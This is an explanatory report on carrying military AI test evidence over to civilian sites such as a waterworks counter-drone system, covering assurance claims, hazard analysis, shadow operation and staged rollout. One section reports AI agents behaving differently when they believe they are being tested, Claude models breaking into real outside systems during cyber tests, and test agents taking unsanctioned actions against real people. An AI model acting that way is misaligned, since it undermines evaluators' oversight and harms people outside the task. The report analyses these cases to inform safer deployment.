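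In the last exercise, in October 2020, utility volunteers and National Guard members operated the tools themselves. This is much better evidence for a power company than a demonstration by the developers, because the operators had the same kind of job as the company's staff. But DARPA's account includes no detection or false-alarm rates, so the company can't calculate how often the tools would fail. The test grid was also small, whereas a real one can have tens of thousands of points to monitor.

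DARPA's accounts of this work don't describe any utility installing an AI system that an armed force had already tested for its own use. The closest case is SecureSmart, a commercial product from Perspecta Labs, the company that developed the radio-signal sensor. DARPA says the product has adopted technology from the programme and that utilities use it to detect intrusions in wireless networks. SecureSmart differs from a transferred military system because DARPA developed the underlying tools for the grid from the start, and because the product alerts people but doesn't operate the grid.

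### From planted flaws to real ones

In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams built programs that used language models to find and repair security flaws in software without human help. *SoK* (2026), a research review of the competition, explains that the programs worked on real open-source projects written in C and Java. The organisers planted flaws in the code so they could score the results.

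According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the programs together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws in the final and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and produced repairs for 11. They did about equally well on planted flaws in C and Java, but CyberScoop reported that they repaired 11 of the 12 real flaws in Java and none of the six in C.

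| Flaws that the programs found | Repaired | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Planted, both languages | 43 of 54 | 80% |
| Real, Java | 11 of 12 | 92% |
| Real, C | 0 of 6 | 0% |

If the programs had repaired real flaws at the same rate as planted ones, they would have fixed about five of the six real flaws in C. The sample is small, and the project's maintainers fixed one of the six at about the same time. Still, results on planted flaws were a poor predictor of results on real flaws in C, even though both were in the same kind of software. This matters to a utility because manufacturers often write the software for industrial controllers in C. The 18 real flaws the programs found also don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many they missed.

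Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had to change their programs for use outside the competition so that the programs could find flaws that weren't planted, accept a wider range of inputs and produce reports that people could read. One team, Trail of Bits, built a new system to examine the software inside medical devices, because that software usually comes as machine code instead of readable source code. The team's competition score therefore doesn't measure how well the new system works.

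By March 2026 the finalists' programs had gone on to find 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux. Utilities and other infrastructure operators have been slower to adopt them, and Theori, the third-placed team, had agreements with fewer than five. Many operators run heavily customised equipment and struggle to test a repair before they install it, so programs that can check their own repairs could be especially valuable to them.

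These results concern programs that examine code and propose repairs, which an engineer can reject before they reach a pump. An agent that defends a running network may disconnect a controller before anyone reviews the decision. To learn how well such an agent's performance in simulation carries over to a real network, researchers would have to test it on a simulated network and then on a real one, counting interrupted services as well as stopped attacks. The AI Cyber Challenge was not designed to make that comparison.

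### When a model treats a test differently from real use

Unlike a radar, a language model may act differently when its inputs contain clues that it is in a test, such as invented company names or an unusually tidy network. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. A test can therefore give a misleading result even if it copies the real site's equipment well.

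Suppose an agent breaks a safety rule in 1% of the tasks it treats as tests and 10% of the tasks it treats as real. Suppose also that it treats 90% of the army's test tasks as tests, but only 20% of its tasks at a waterworks.

Army test: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

Waterworks: 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%

The agent breaks the rule more than four times as often at the waterworks, even though the model and tasks are the same. Running 10,000 more army tests would only make the 1.9% estimate more precise. Testers could use the transport formula to correct the figure if they knew how the agent had treated each task, but they can only infer this from its written reasoning or by asking it, and either could give the wrong answer.

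The error can also be in the opposite direction, if a model is more reckless because it treats its surroundings as a simulation. In September 2026 Anthropic reported on four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A model that made the same mistake at a waterworks could treat live pumps as part of an exercise.

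Another incident suggests that telling the model the network is real may not be enough. In July 2026, agents in a test by the UK AI Security Institute took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes the institute's count of 19 such cases across 122 test attempts. These actions failed, and the institute knew of no real harm. It later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. In October it reported that this did not reduce the rate of attacks, even though the model often answered, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

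The model's belief about the test therefore can't be the whole explanation. The replay also shows that a model's answers to questions about safety can be a poor guide to its actions. A buyer should give much more weight to a record of what the agent did than to a military report that it "understood" its rules.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay and more often said they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone doesn't show whether they are safer or behaved better because they recognised the test.

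Both organisations tested the models on tasks that involved hacking, without the usual cyber safeguards, so the results don't give an error rate for an agent that schedules pumps. They are better evidence for keeping limits outside the model, because a program that blocks a dangerous valve command works the same way whether or not the model treats the command as part of a test.

### What official guidance recommends

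CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They recommend sending data out of the control network for the AI to analyse, without giving the AI permanent access to that network, and limiting active control by AI unless a person is involved. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Both documents are guidance, and CISA describes its own as voluntary.

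CISA recommends testing first on equipment set aside for the purpose, then on more realistic copies with real hardware attached, and only then on the live system. A military result might shorten the first stage if it shows that the software works reliably. It can't replace the later stages unless the military used the same controllers and connections as the civilian site. Operators should also compare the rate of false alarms with the rate of real faults.

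The guidance allows for some military evidence. One of its examples is a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead and recommends maintenance. If an army had used the same software on the same model of generator, with similar loads and servicing, its record could be quite informative. A false alarm would mainly waste money, and an engineer could inspect the generator before replacing anything. The record would be of little use if the utility let the software shut the generator down.

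*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines a plan by NIST, the US standards institute, to adapt its AI risk framework to critical infrastructure. One of its examples is a plant-monitoring system that operators watch for changes "outside verified regions of validity". A military test report could help define such a region if it listed the conditions tested. The note is only a plan, so it doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough.

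Agents also need a safe way to stop. In advice on using them for cyber defence, Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggests monitoring them live and having a way to interrupt them. At a waterworks, stopping an agent halfway through a task could leave one valve closed before another has opened. CISA therefore recommends a fallback to conventional automation or manual control. It also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand, and a short military trial wouldn't reveal that loss.

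## What further testing does a move to a civilian site need?

A waterworks manager who has an army's test report still has to decide what to retest, what to test for the first time, and when to let anyone rely on the system. The procedure below has seven steps, each followed by a note on whether it comes from published guidance or is an inference from the evidence on how test results transfer between settings.

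1. State the safety claim for the named site (guidance).
2. List the differences in the system, its surroundings and the harm people will accept (guidance for the first two, inference for the third).
3. Analyse the hazards afresh (guidance written for military moves).
4. Sort each military result as usable, usable after reweighting, or unusable (inference).
5. Test the gaps (guidance for site surveys and exercises, inference for most of the rest).
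6. Introduce the system in stages (guidance, with published mathematics for the pace).
7. Set the dates and changes that end the validity of the evidence (guidance).

Suppose a counter-drone system has passed army trials on a desert range, where testers jammed its receivers and flew attack drones at it. A waterworks on the edge of a town now wants to use it. The system has a radar, radio receivers, a camera with a trained classifier, and a jammer that only the local police may switch on. All figures for this system are hypothetical.

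### The claim and the differences

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose a process for the US Defense Department in which the main claim always refers to a defined scope. Within that scope, the system must achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks". The waterworks has to replace "unacceptable" with numbers, for example:

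- On at least 70% of hostile flights, the guard gets an alarm 60 seconds or more before the drone reaches the pumps.
- The guard gets no more than five false alarms a day.
- In any year, the chance that the jammer disrupts an aircraft, an emergency call or the pumps is below one in 1,000.

Separate claims are useful because the system may meet some and fail others. If it meets the first two, the waterworks can install the sensors without the jammer.

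The first differences to list are in the equipment. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from a Washington think tank, recommends that military contracts require suppliers to disclose which parts use AI, so that testers don't overlook "hidden AI". A utility can ask for the same disclosure, along with the software version and settings from the army's trials. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Detection* (2019), a list of questions for buyers, also covers the library of known drone signals that many radio detectors depend on. If the supplier has changed the library since the trials, the detector may recognise different drones.

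Resilience Media (2026) reports that CISA advises infrastructure operators to analyse a facility's location, layout and exposure before choosing sensors. The FAA lists power lines, LED lights and electric motors among the things that can disturb a sensor, and a waterworks has large motors in its pumps. In Britain, the NPSA, the government's adviser on protective security, tells site managers in *Countering Threats From Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2023) to identify likely launch points and lawful drone flights nearby. This guidance explicitly excludes military drones, so a British site that follows it plans for a different threat from the one an army tests against.

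Differences in acceptable harm are easy to miss because a survey doesn't show them. A drone could fall anywhere on the range, but the waterworks manager has to mark the road, the houses and the chlorine store on a map and decide with the police where a drone must not come down.

### Hazards in the new setting

A 2024 white paper on testing military AI calls for a rigorous process to identify, analyse and remedy hazards before a military AI system enters a new operational context, or when its surroundings change significantly. A group of American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed the paper in December 2024, after nearly two years of unofficial talks. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises the paper's 22 practices, including this one.

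*AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* also calls for testing before every redeployment to a different operational environment. These tests may differ in depth and breadth from the original ones, so a move doesn't require repeating all the original testing. Test plans should identify possible catastrophic errors and use red teams, who attack the system and the assumptions behind its design. Testers should also find out how well human operators can supervise the system under operational conditions. The paper recommends caution where a system's effects are unknown or disputed, until states have more experience.

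These practices are not binding and concern armed forces, so applying them to a waterworks is an inference, though it seems a safe one. If armed forces should look for new hazards when they move a system between military settings, a utility has at least as much reason to look when it brings the system close to people's homes.

At the waterworks, the analysis can cover what happens if each function acts wrongly, acts late or fails to act. If the jammer comes on by mistake, it may stop a surveyor's drone over the road. Even when it comes on correctly, it may cut the radio link between two pumping stations, a hazard that didn't exist on a range without pumps. If the camera labels a drone as a bird, the guard may never call the police.

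### Sorting the army's results

A result can be used unchanged if none of the listed differences affects it. It can be used after reweighting if only the mix of conditions has changed and the army's report gives separate counts for each condition. It can't be used if the trials left out the condition that matters, or if the correct answer has changed.

| Military result | Sorted as | What it still supports | Test to add |
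|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver kept accurate time under jamming | Usable | Resistance of the same receiver to the same signals | Slow false time signal, sent through a cable |
| Measured emissions at each power setting | Usable | Output of the same transmitter, antenna and filters | Emission test with neighbours' equipment |
| Detected 96% of drones in open country and 70% in dense radio traffic | Usable after reweighting | About 75% detection in the site's mix | Radio recordings, then flights near the pumps |
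| Jammer stopped 190 of 200 drones | Usable after reweighting by drone model | Ability to stop those models at those distances | Loss-of-link flights |
| Flagged 1% of harmless objects, all desert birds | Unusable | Nothing about gulls or delivery drones | Shadow operation |
| Soldiers judged each alarm within ten seconds | Unusable | Only that a trained crew can read the screen that fast | Unannounced trials with the guard and police |
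| No aircraft harmed | Unusable | Nothing, because no aircraft flew nearby | Emission test and a check of the aircraft shut-off |
| Attackers failed to break into the system | Usable for unchanged parts | Security of the same software and connections | Security test of the new connections |

An assessor can give earlier test results partial credit when the main doubt is whether the new setting is harder. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate this credit for a self-driving car that has driven in a city through the winter without a failure and will now drive there in summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. At that level of confidence, 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. If the car has already completed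 200 summer scenarios, adding the 1,000 winter ones raises confidence in the safety claim from 84% to 90%, and further winter driving adds little.

A move from a desert range to a waterworks is a much bigger change, and it makes some conditions easier and others harder. An assessor might be 90% confident that the receiver will face no worse jamming at the waterworks than on the range, but couldn't be as confident about false alarms, because the desert had no gulls or delivery drones.

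### Recording the site's radio and air traffic

Recordings of the site's normal traffic come first because they supply the weights for the transport formula. They can also show that a site is unsuitable before the waterworks buys a radar. DRONELIFE (2026) reports that a siting guide from the Department of Homeland Security recommends measuring the noise floor, the total background radio energy. A high noise floor hides weak signals from small or distant drones. The guide also warns that clutter, such as unwanted radar echoes from wind turbines, can create false tracks or hide real drones.

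One question on the FAA's list is whether anyone has assessed radio conditions both by day and at night, because airport lighting and its power supply may cause interference only after dark. Engineers should also assess both periods at a waterworks that runs its largest pumps at night. They should note when each pump starts, so that they can match any burst of interference to its cause.

How long to record depends on how rare the important events are. If an event happens at random once a week on average, three weeks of recording have about a 95% chance of catching it. An event that happens once a month needs about three months for the same chance. Testers may need to record seasonal activity, such as crop spraying, in the right season or ask the farmer about it.

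A cheap receiver can log the positions that aircraft broadcast. The manager should also ask the police, the air ambulance service and local flying clubs about aircraft that don't broadcast. The supplier can then replay the radio recordings to an identical receiver in a laboratory and count how often it reports a drone that wasn't there.

Sandia National Laboratories (2019), which advises the US Department of Energy on counter-drone systems, lists background surveys of a site among its tests. It also lists separate measures of baseline and degraded performance. A waterworks could copy this by measuring detection with the pumps off and again with them running.

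### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the system runs at the real site while staff record its outputs but don't act on them. This lets the waterworks learn how the classifier labels local gulls and survey drones without jamming anyone's signals.

If the sensors track 300 objects a day, the system makes 30,000 decisions in 100 days. If it flags 300 harmless objects in that time, its false-alarm rate is 1%, accurate to about a tenth of a percentage point if the objects are independent. They may not be, because the same gulls could return every morning, so the engineers should also compare the rates from different weeks.

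The result for aircraft will be much weaker. If 1,000 legitimate aircraft pass each year, about 270 will pass in 100 days. Even if the system flags none of them, the true rate at which it flags legitimate aircraft could still be about 1%. The jammer therefore needs its separate aircraft shut-off, and engineers should test that device directly.

The value of shadow operation depends on the quality of the log. Salako and Muhammad describe logging each decision with the software version, the sensor data behind it and the conditions at the time. Someone then decides what the correct answer was, using a rule written beforehand and without relying on the system's own score. Salako and Muhammad cite a large American field trial of connected cars, in which recorders collected data ten times a second alongside video. Analysts could then separate valid alerts, false alerts, missed alerts and cases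 in which the system correctly gave no alert, and the same four categories would suit a waterworks.

The correct answer is easier to find when nobody acts on the system's output, because a drone then flies on and a guard may see it photograph a roof or deliver a parcel.

Measuring how often the system misses attackers requires a different method. If one object in 10,000 is hostile, the 30,000 will include about three hostile drones, and staff who check a random sample of the ignored objects will probably find none. The police therefore have to fly test drones themselves, at times and along routes that the supplier doesn't know. The test drones should include the makes that the army left out.

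The 100 days of continuous running could also expose a clock error that builds up slowly, like the Patriot battery's. But shadow operation can't show how the jammer would affect a drone or the neighbours, or whether the guard would respond to a real alarm.

### Emissions and lost links

An emission test should start with a list of the radio equipment near the site. For this waterworks, the list might include the pumps' own radio links, a substation's clock, a mobile-phone mast and the navigation receivers of helicopters that land at the hospital. In a shielded laboratory, engineers feed the jammer's signal into a spare unit of each type and raise the power until the unit fails. They then calculate how strong the signal would be at the equipment's actual location.

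Suppose the pump radio doesn't fail until the signal is 100 times as strong as calculated. That margin may be large enough to cover reflections and small errors in the calculation. If the radio fails at only twice the calculated strength, the jammer needs less power, a better filter or a different position.

Testing has to include the neighbours' equipment because a written warning may not prevent interference. After the false collision warnings near Washington in March 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said the FAA had previously warned the navy and the Secret Service against using the frequency band involved, according to Air Freight News. The Secret Service disputes its role, but if Cruz was right, the interference happened even though both agencies had been warned.

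The engineers should also measure what the sensors transmit, because the FAA warns that detectors sold as "passive" may still transmit during installation, calibration or software upgrades. HSToday's *S&T Lab Works With State and Local Agencies to Counter Drones* notes that nearby counter-drone systems can also interfere with one another, so a waterworks beside a stadium or airport should ask which of these systems its neighbours operate.

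Loss-of-link tests show where a drone goes once a jammer has cut its link to the operator. Norton, Donoghue and Gavriel (2025) offer a model for such tests in *UA-1 PH2 DECISIVE Testing Handbook*, based on tests of small drones for the US Army. They placed markers every 100 metres and flew each drone outwards until its operator lost control of it or no longer had a usable picture. They then used that distance in a separate test of whether the drone could return by itself.

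Three of the eight drones couldn't return automatically. Three others came back to within two metres of their starting point when they used satellite navigation, but one of these, the Skydio X2D, missed by 41 metres when it used its camera and motion sensors instead. If a jammer blocked satellite signals as well as the control link, a drone that would otherwise land near its starting point might therefore land on the road. The handbook says that its results describe each drone at the time of testing and may change with updates.

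The police can do a simple version of this test in a closed field by marking out the waterworks' roads and buildings and switching off a drone's controller in mid-flight. This cuts the link without transmitting any noise, so it needs no permission to jam. It doesn't show what happens when the drone also loses satellite navigation, and testing that requires a laboratory or an authorised range. If a common drone model regularly lands inside the area marked as the chlorine store, the police should not jam that model near the real store.

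### The guard, the police and an intruder

The FAA advises that detection equipment probably needs dedicated, specially trained staff to recognise false alarms. A waterworks with one night guard should therefore test that guard on an ordinary night, after several weeks without a real alarm. The police would fly a drone without warning and record when the alarm sounds, when the guard checks the camera, when the officer makes a decision and where the drone is by then. Some trials should include a fault, such as an unplugged cable.

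The first claim requires an alarm 60 seconds before the drone reaches the pumps. If the guard takes 40 seconds to check the camera and the officer takes another 40 to decide, the jammer comes on too late even when the system meets that claim. The manager then has to extend the sensors' range, shorten the procedure or plan another way to protect the pumps.

Even after twenty successful trials in a row, the failure rate could still be about 14%. Twenty trials are therefore too few to support a claim about rare accidents, but even a few can expose a procedure that doesn't work. CISA offers ready-made discussion exercises on drone incidents. These are a cheap way to check whether the guard knows whom to call, but they can't measure how long a tired person takes to respond.

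Security tests look for ways to defeat or misuse the system. Questions on the FAA's list include whether the manufacturer can start software updates without the owner's consent, and whether someone could add drones to a list of approved aircraft without the operator's knowledge. An intruder who can edit the approved list can make the system treat a hostile drone as friendly, without jamming anything.

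The testers should try this on a copy of the system, and send the copy false aircraft positions to see whether an attacker could keep the jammer switched off. They should also try to get from the counter-drone network into the network that controls the pumps. The army's security test didn't cover this route because its test range had no pumps.

### Widening use in stages

C-UAS Hub's *A Guide To Selecting C-UAS Technology* (2023) outlines the NPSA's guide to choosing counter-drone technology, which places testing at the site between installation and the move to live operations. The waterworks could make that move in stages. After shadow operation, the guard would see the alarms and call the police, but nobody would use the jammer. Later, the police could use it at low power, with the antenna pointing away from the hospital. If that went well, they could extend the hours and directions of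 use.

Engineers call it confidence bootstrapping when limited use of a system produces the evidence for wider use. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes a similar argument for aircraft. A new type may make only about 1,000 test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 family had flown more than 62 million times by the time of the paper. The tests can't support a safety claim about a whole fleet's lifetime, but they can help to support one about the first six months with a few aircraft. Safe flights in those months then support a claim about the next six.

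Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how fast such an expansion can go. The assessor first states a probability, P, that the system has no fault that could cause the harm in question. If operation so far has been free of accidents, the chance that the next period will be too is at least the lowest value of:

(P + (1 − P) × s^(k+1)) ÷ (P + (1 − P) × s)

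Here k is the length of the next period divided by the length of the past one, and s is the chance that a faulty system would have had no accident in the past period. Nobody knows s, so the assessor uses whichever value gives the lowest result. If P is 92% and k is 5, the lowest result is about 95%, which occurs when s is about 0.7. Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for the period that meets the required confidence. The table gives the horizon after ten months of safe use at one site, if the waterworks requires 95% confidence.

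| Confidence before use that no dangerous fault exists | Further use supported |
|---:|---:|
| 92% | 50 months |
| 82% | 10 months |
| 50% | 2 months |
| 7% | 12 days |

The method suits a simple device much better than a classifier. Engineers might be 92% confident that there is no dangerous fault in a shut-off that blocks the jammer whenever an aircraft's signal arrives. Hardly anyone could claim even 50% confidence in the same for a neural network that recognises drones. If the assessor believes only that the failure rate is extremely low, not zero, the same figures hold approximately for an early period when that rate would add very little risk.

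Fifty months at one site is the same amount of use as ten months at five sites, so a growing network reaches its horizon sooner. If a supplier adds sites at a steady rate, the horizon in calendar time is (√(k + 1) − 1) times the period of use so far. If k is 5, a year of safe use supports only about another 17 months.

The system and its pattern of use must also stay the same. Ten months at one reservoir are weak evidence of safety at another beside an airport, and a quiet winter is weak evidence of safety during a summer with many hobby drones. For the jammer, the waterworks should count occasions of use instead of months. If the police have used it twice, the record contains two uses, however long the jammer has stood on the roof. Under this method, one accident cancels all the confidence gained, and the waterworks would have to return to an earlier stage.

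*Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), a talk about self-driving cars, rejects phased deployment as a way to avoid the high cost of testing. It concludes that such schemes "won't work the way you hope they will", and that "safety testing" on the road with no driver is unsafe. The objection is strong wherever the first stage puts the public at risk, because there is the least evidence that the system is safe when people are first exposed to it. Bishop and colleagues also require reasonable confidence before any use begins.

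Shadow operation partly answers the objection because it can't jam a neighbour's signals. But the waterworks needs the results of the emission and loss-of-link tests before it first uses the jammer live. At each later stage, the manager should recheck the whole assurance case as well as count the quiet months.

### When the evidence expires

Kapusta and colleagues require continued assurance work, including new checks at regular intervals and after particular events. They also require an assurance plan that explains how the developers will maintain confidence over the system's life. The CNAS white paper also calls for plans to check whether fielded systems still meet their goals, with special care for systems that keep learning.

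For the waterworks, a year is a reasonable first interval because it covers every season. This choice is a judgement, since neither framework gives a number. The manager should also write down the changes that end the validity of particular results:

- A new classifier or signal library ends the detection and false-alarm results.
- A new antenna, filter or power setting ends the emission results.
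- A new phone mast, helicopter route or housing estate reopens the hazard analysis.
- A new guard company or a longer police response time ends the results of the staff trials.

A change should invalidate only the test results it could affect. If the supplier updates the classifier, engineers don't need to measure the jammer's emissions again unless the update can also change the transmitter's settings. They can run the old and new classifiers on the sensor recordings from shadow operation and compare their mistakes, which is much quicker than waiting another 100 days.

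Drone traffic near a site can grow gradually. The NPSA cites an estimate that Britain could have more than 76,000 commercial drones by 2030. If parcel deliveries double the number of lawful drones near the reservoir, the guard will get more false alarms from the same software. A monthly count of harmless drones, with a limit that triggers a new review, would catch the increase before the next annual date.

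### When the threat is urgent or the utility is small

A manager who expects an attack next week can't wait for 100 days of shadow operation, but some of the most important tests are quick. The laser tests at White Sands took two days, and the FAA and the Pentagon announced their agreement about a month later. A laboratory may be able to check the jammer against a few neighbouring devices in about the same time as the laser tests, and the police need only an afternoon to fly drones with the controller switched off.

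Urgency can also justify accepting more harm. If a successful attack would cut off a town's water, the police may reasonably accept a higher chance of disturbing phone calls for a few days. They should then write the higher figure into the safety claim, with an end date. If they keep the old figure and skip the tests, they are promising the neighbours a level of safety they have no evidence for.

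The waterworks can often start with detection only, which gives the guard some warning while tests of the jammer continue. Autonomy Global's *FIFA's World Cup Will Be America's Biggest Counter‑UAS Stress Test* reports that the FBI used technical means to stop about 175 of more than 1,400 illegal drones detected at major events in recent years. Agents dealt with the others by detecting them, finding the pilots or watching from another drone. A waterworks can't send a team across a field within a minute, so it shouldn't expect the same success. But the guard could stop a pump, close a door or move staff indoors without putting an aircraft at risk.

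Cost is a harder problem for small utilities. A $250 million federal grant for counter-drone equipment and training went only to the 11 states hosting World Cup matches and to the Washington area, DRONELIFE reported in May 2026. Free federal advice is more widely available. According to HSToday, the National Urban Security Technology Laboratory helps state and local agencies at no charge, and for the World Cup it worked with the host cities on radio surveys, studies of what the sensors can see, and site plans. A publicly owned waterworks might get this help directly or through its local police.

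Shared tests would save more, because much of the work doesn't depend on the site. In Britain, the NPSA evaluates counter-drone systems at a live test site without charging the manufacturer. DRONELIFE reported in January that the Home Office now requires this evaluation for the systems it buys. The NPSA measures how well a system detects a launch, tracks a drone and identifies it, and lists successful products in a catalogue for people who protect sensitive sites. Testing under its separate standard for equipment that disables drones had not begun because there was still no legal framework for it, so the catalogue can't yet replace an emission test.

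Ten water companies in one region could extend this model by sharing the cost of one set of emission tests, loss-of-link flights and security tests on the same version of the system. Each would still have to record its own radio traffic, run the sensors in shadow operation and test its own guards. The shared results would apply only while all ten kept the same equipment and settings, which would give them a reason to buy and update together.

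Temporary approval can cover the period before all the results arrive. The police and the waterworks could agree to allow low-power jamming in one direction for 90 days, with an officer on site and the aircraft shut-off active. This agreement would be in addition to any legal approval the equipment needs. The first 90 days would rely on the laboratory tests and confidence in the design, because the site would have no record of use. Renewal should depend on complete logs, including every false alarm and neighbour's complaint, and on how many times the police had used the jammer.
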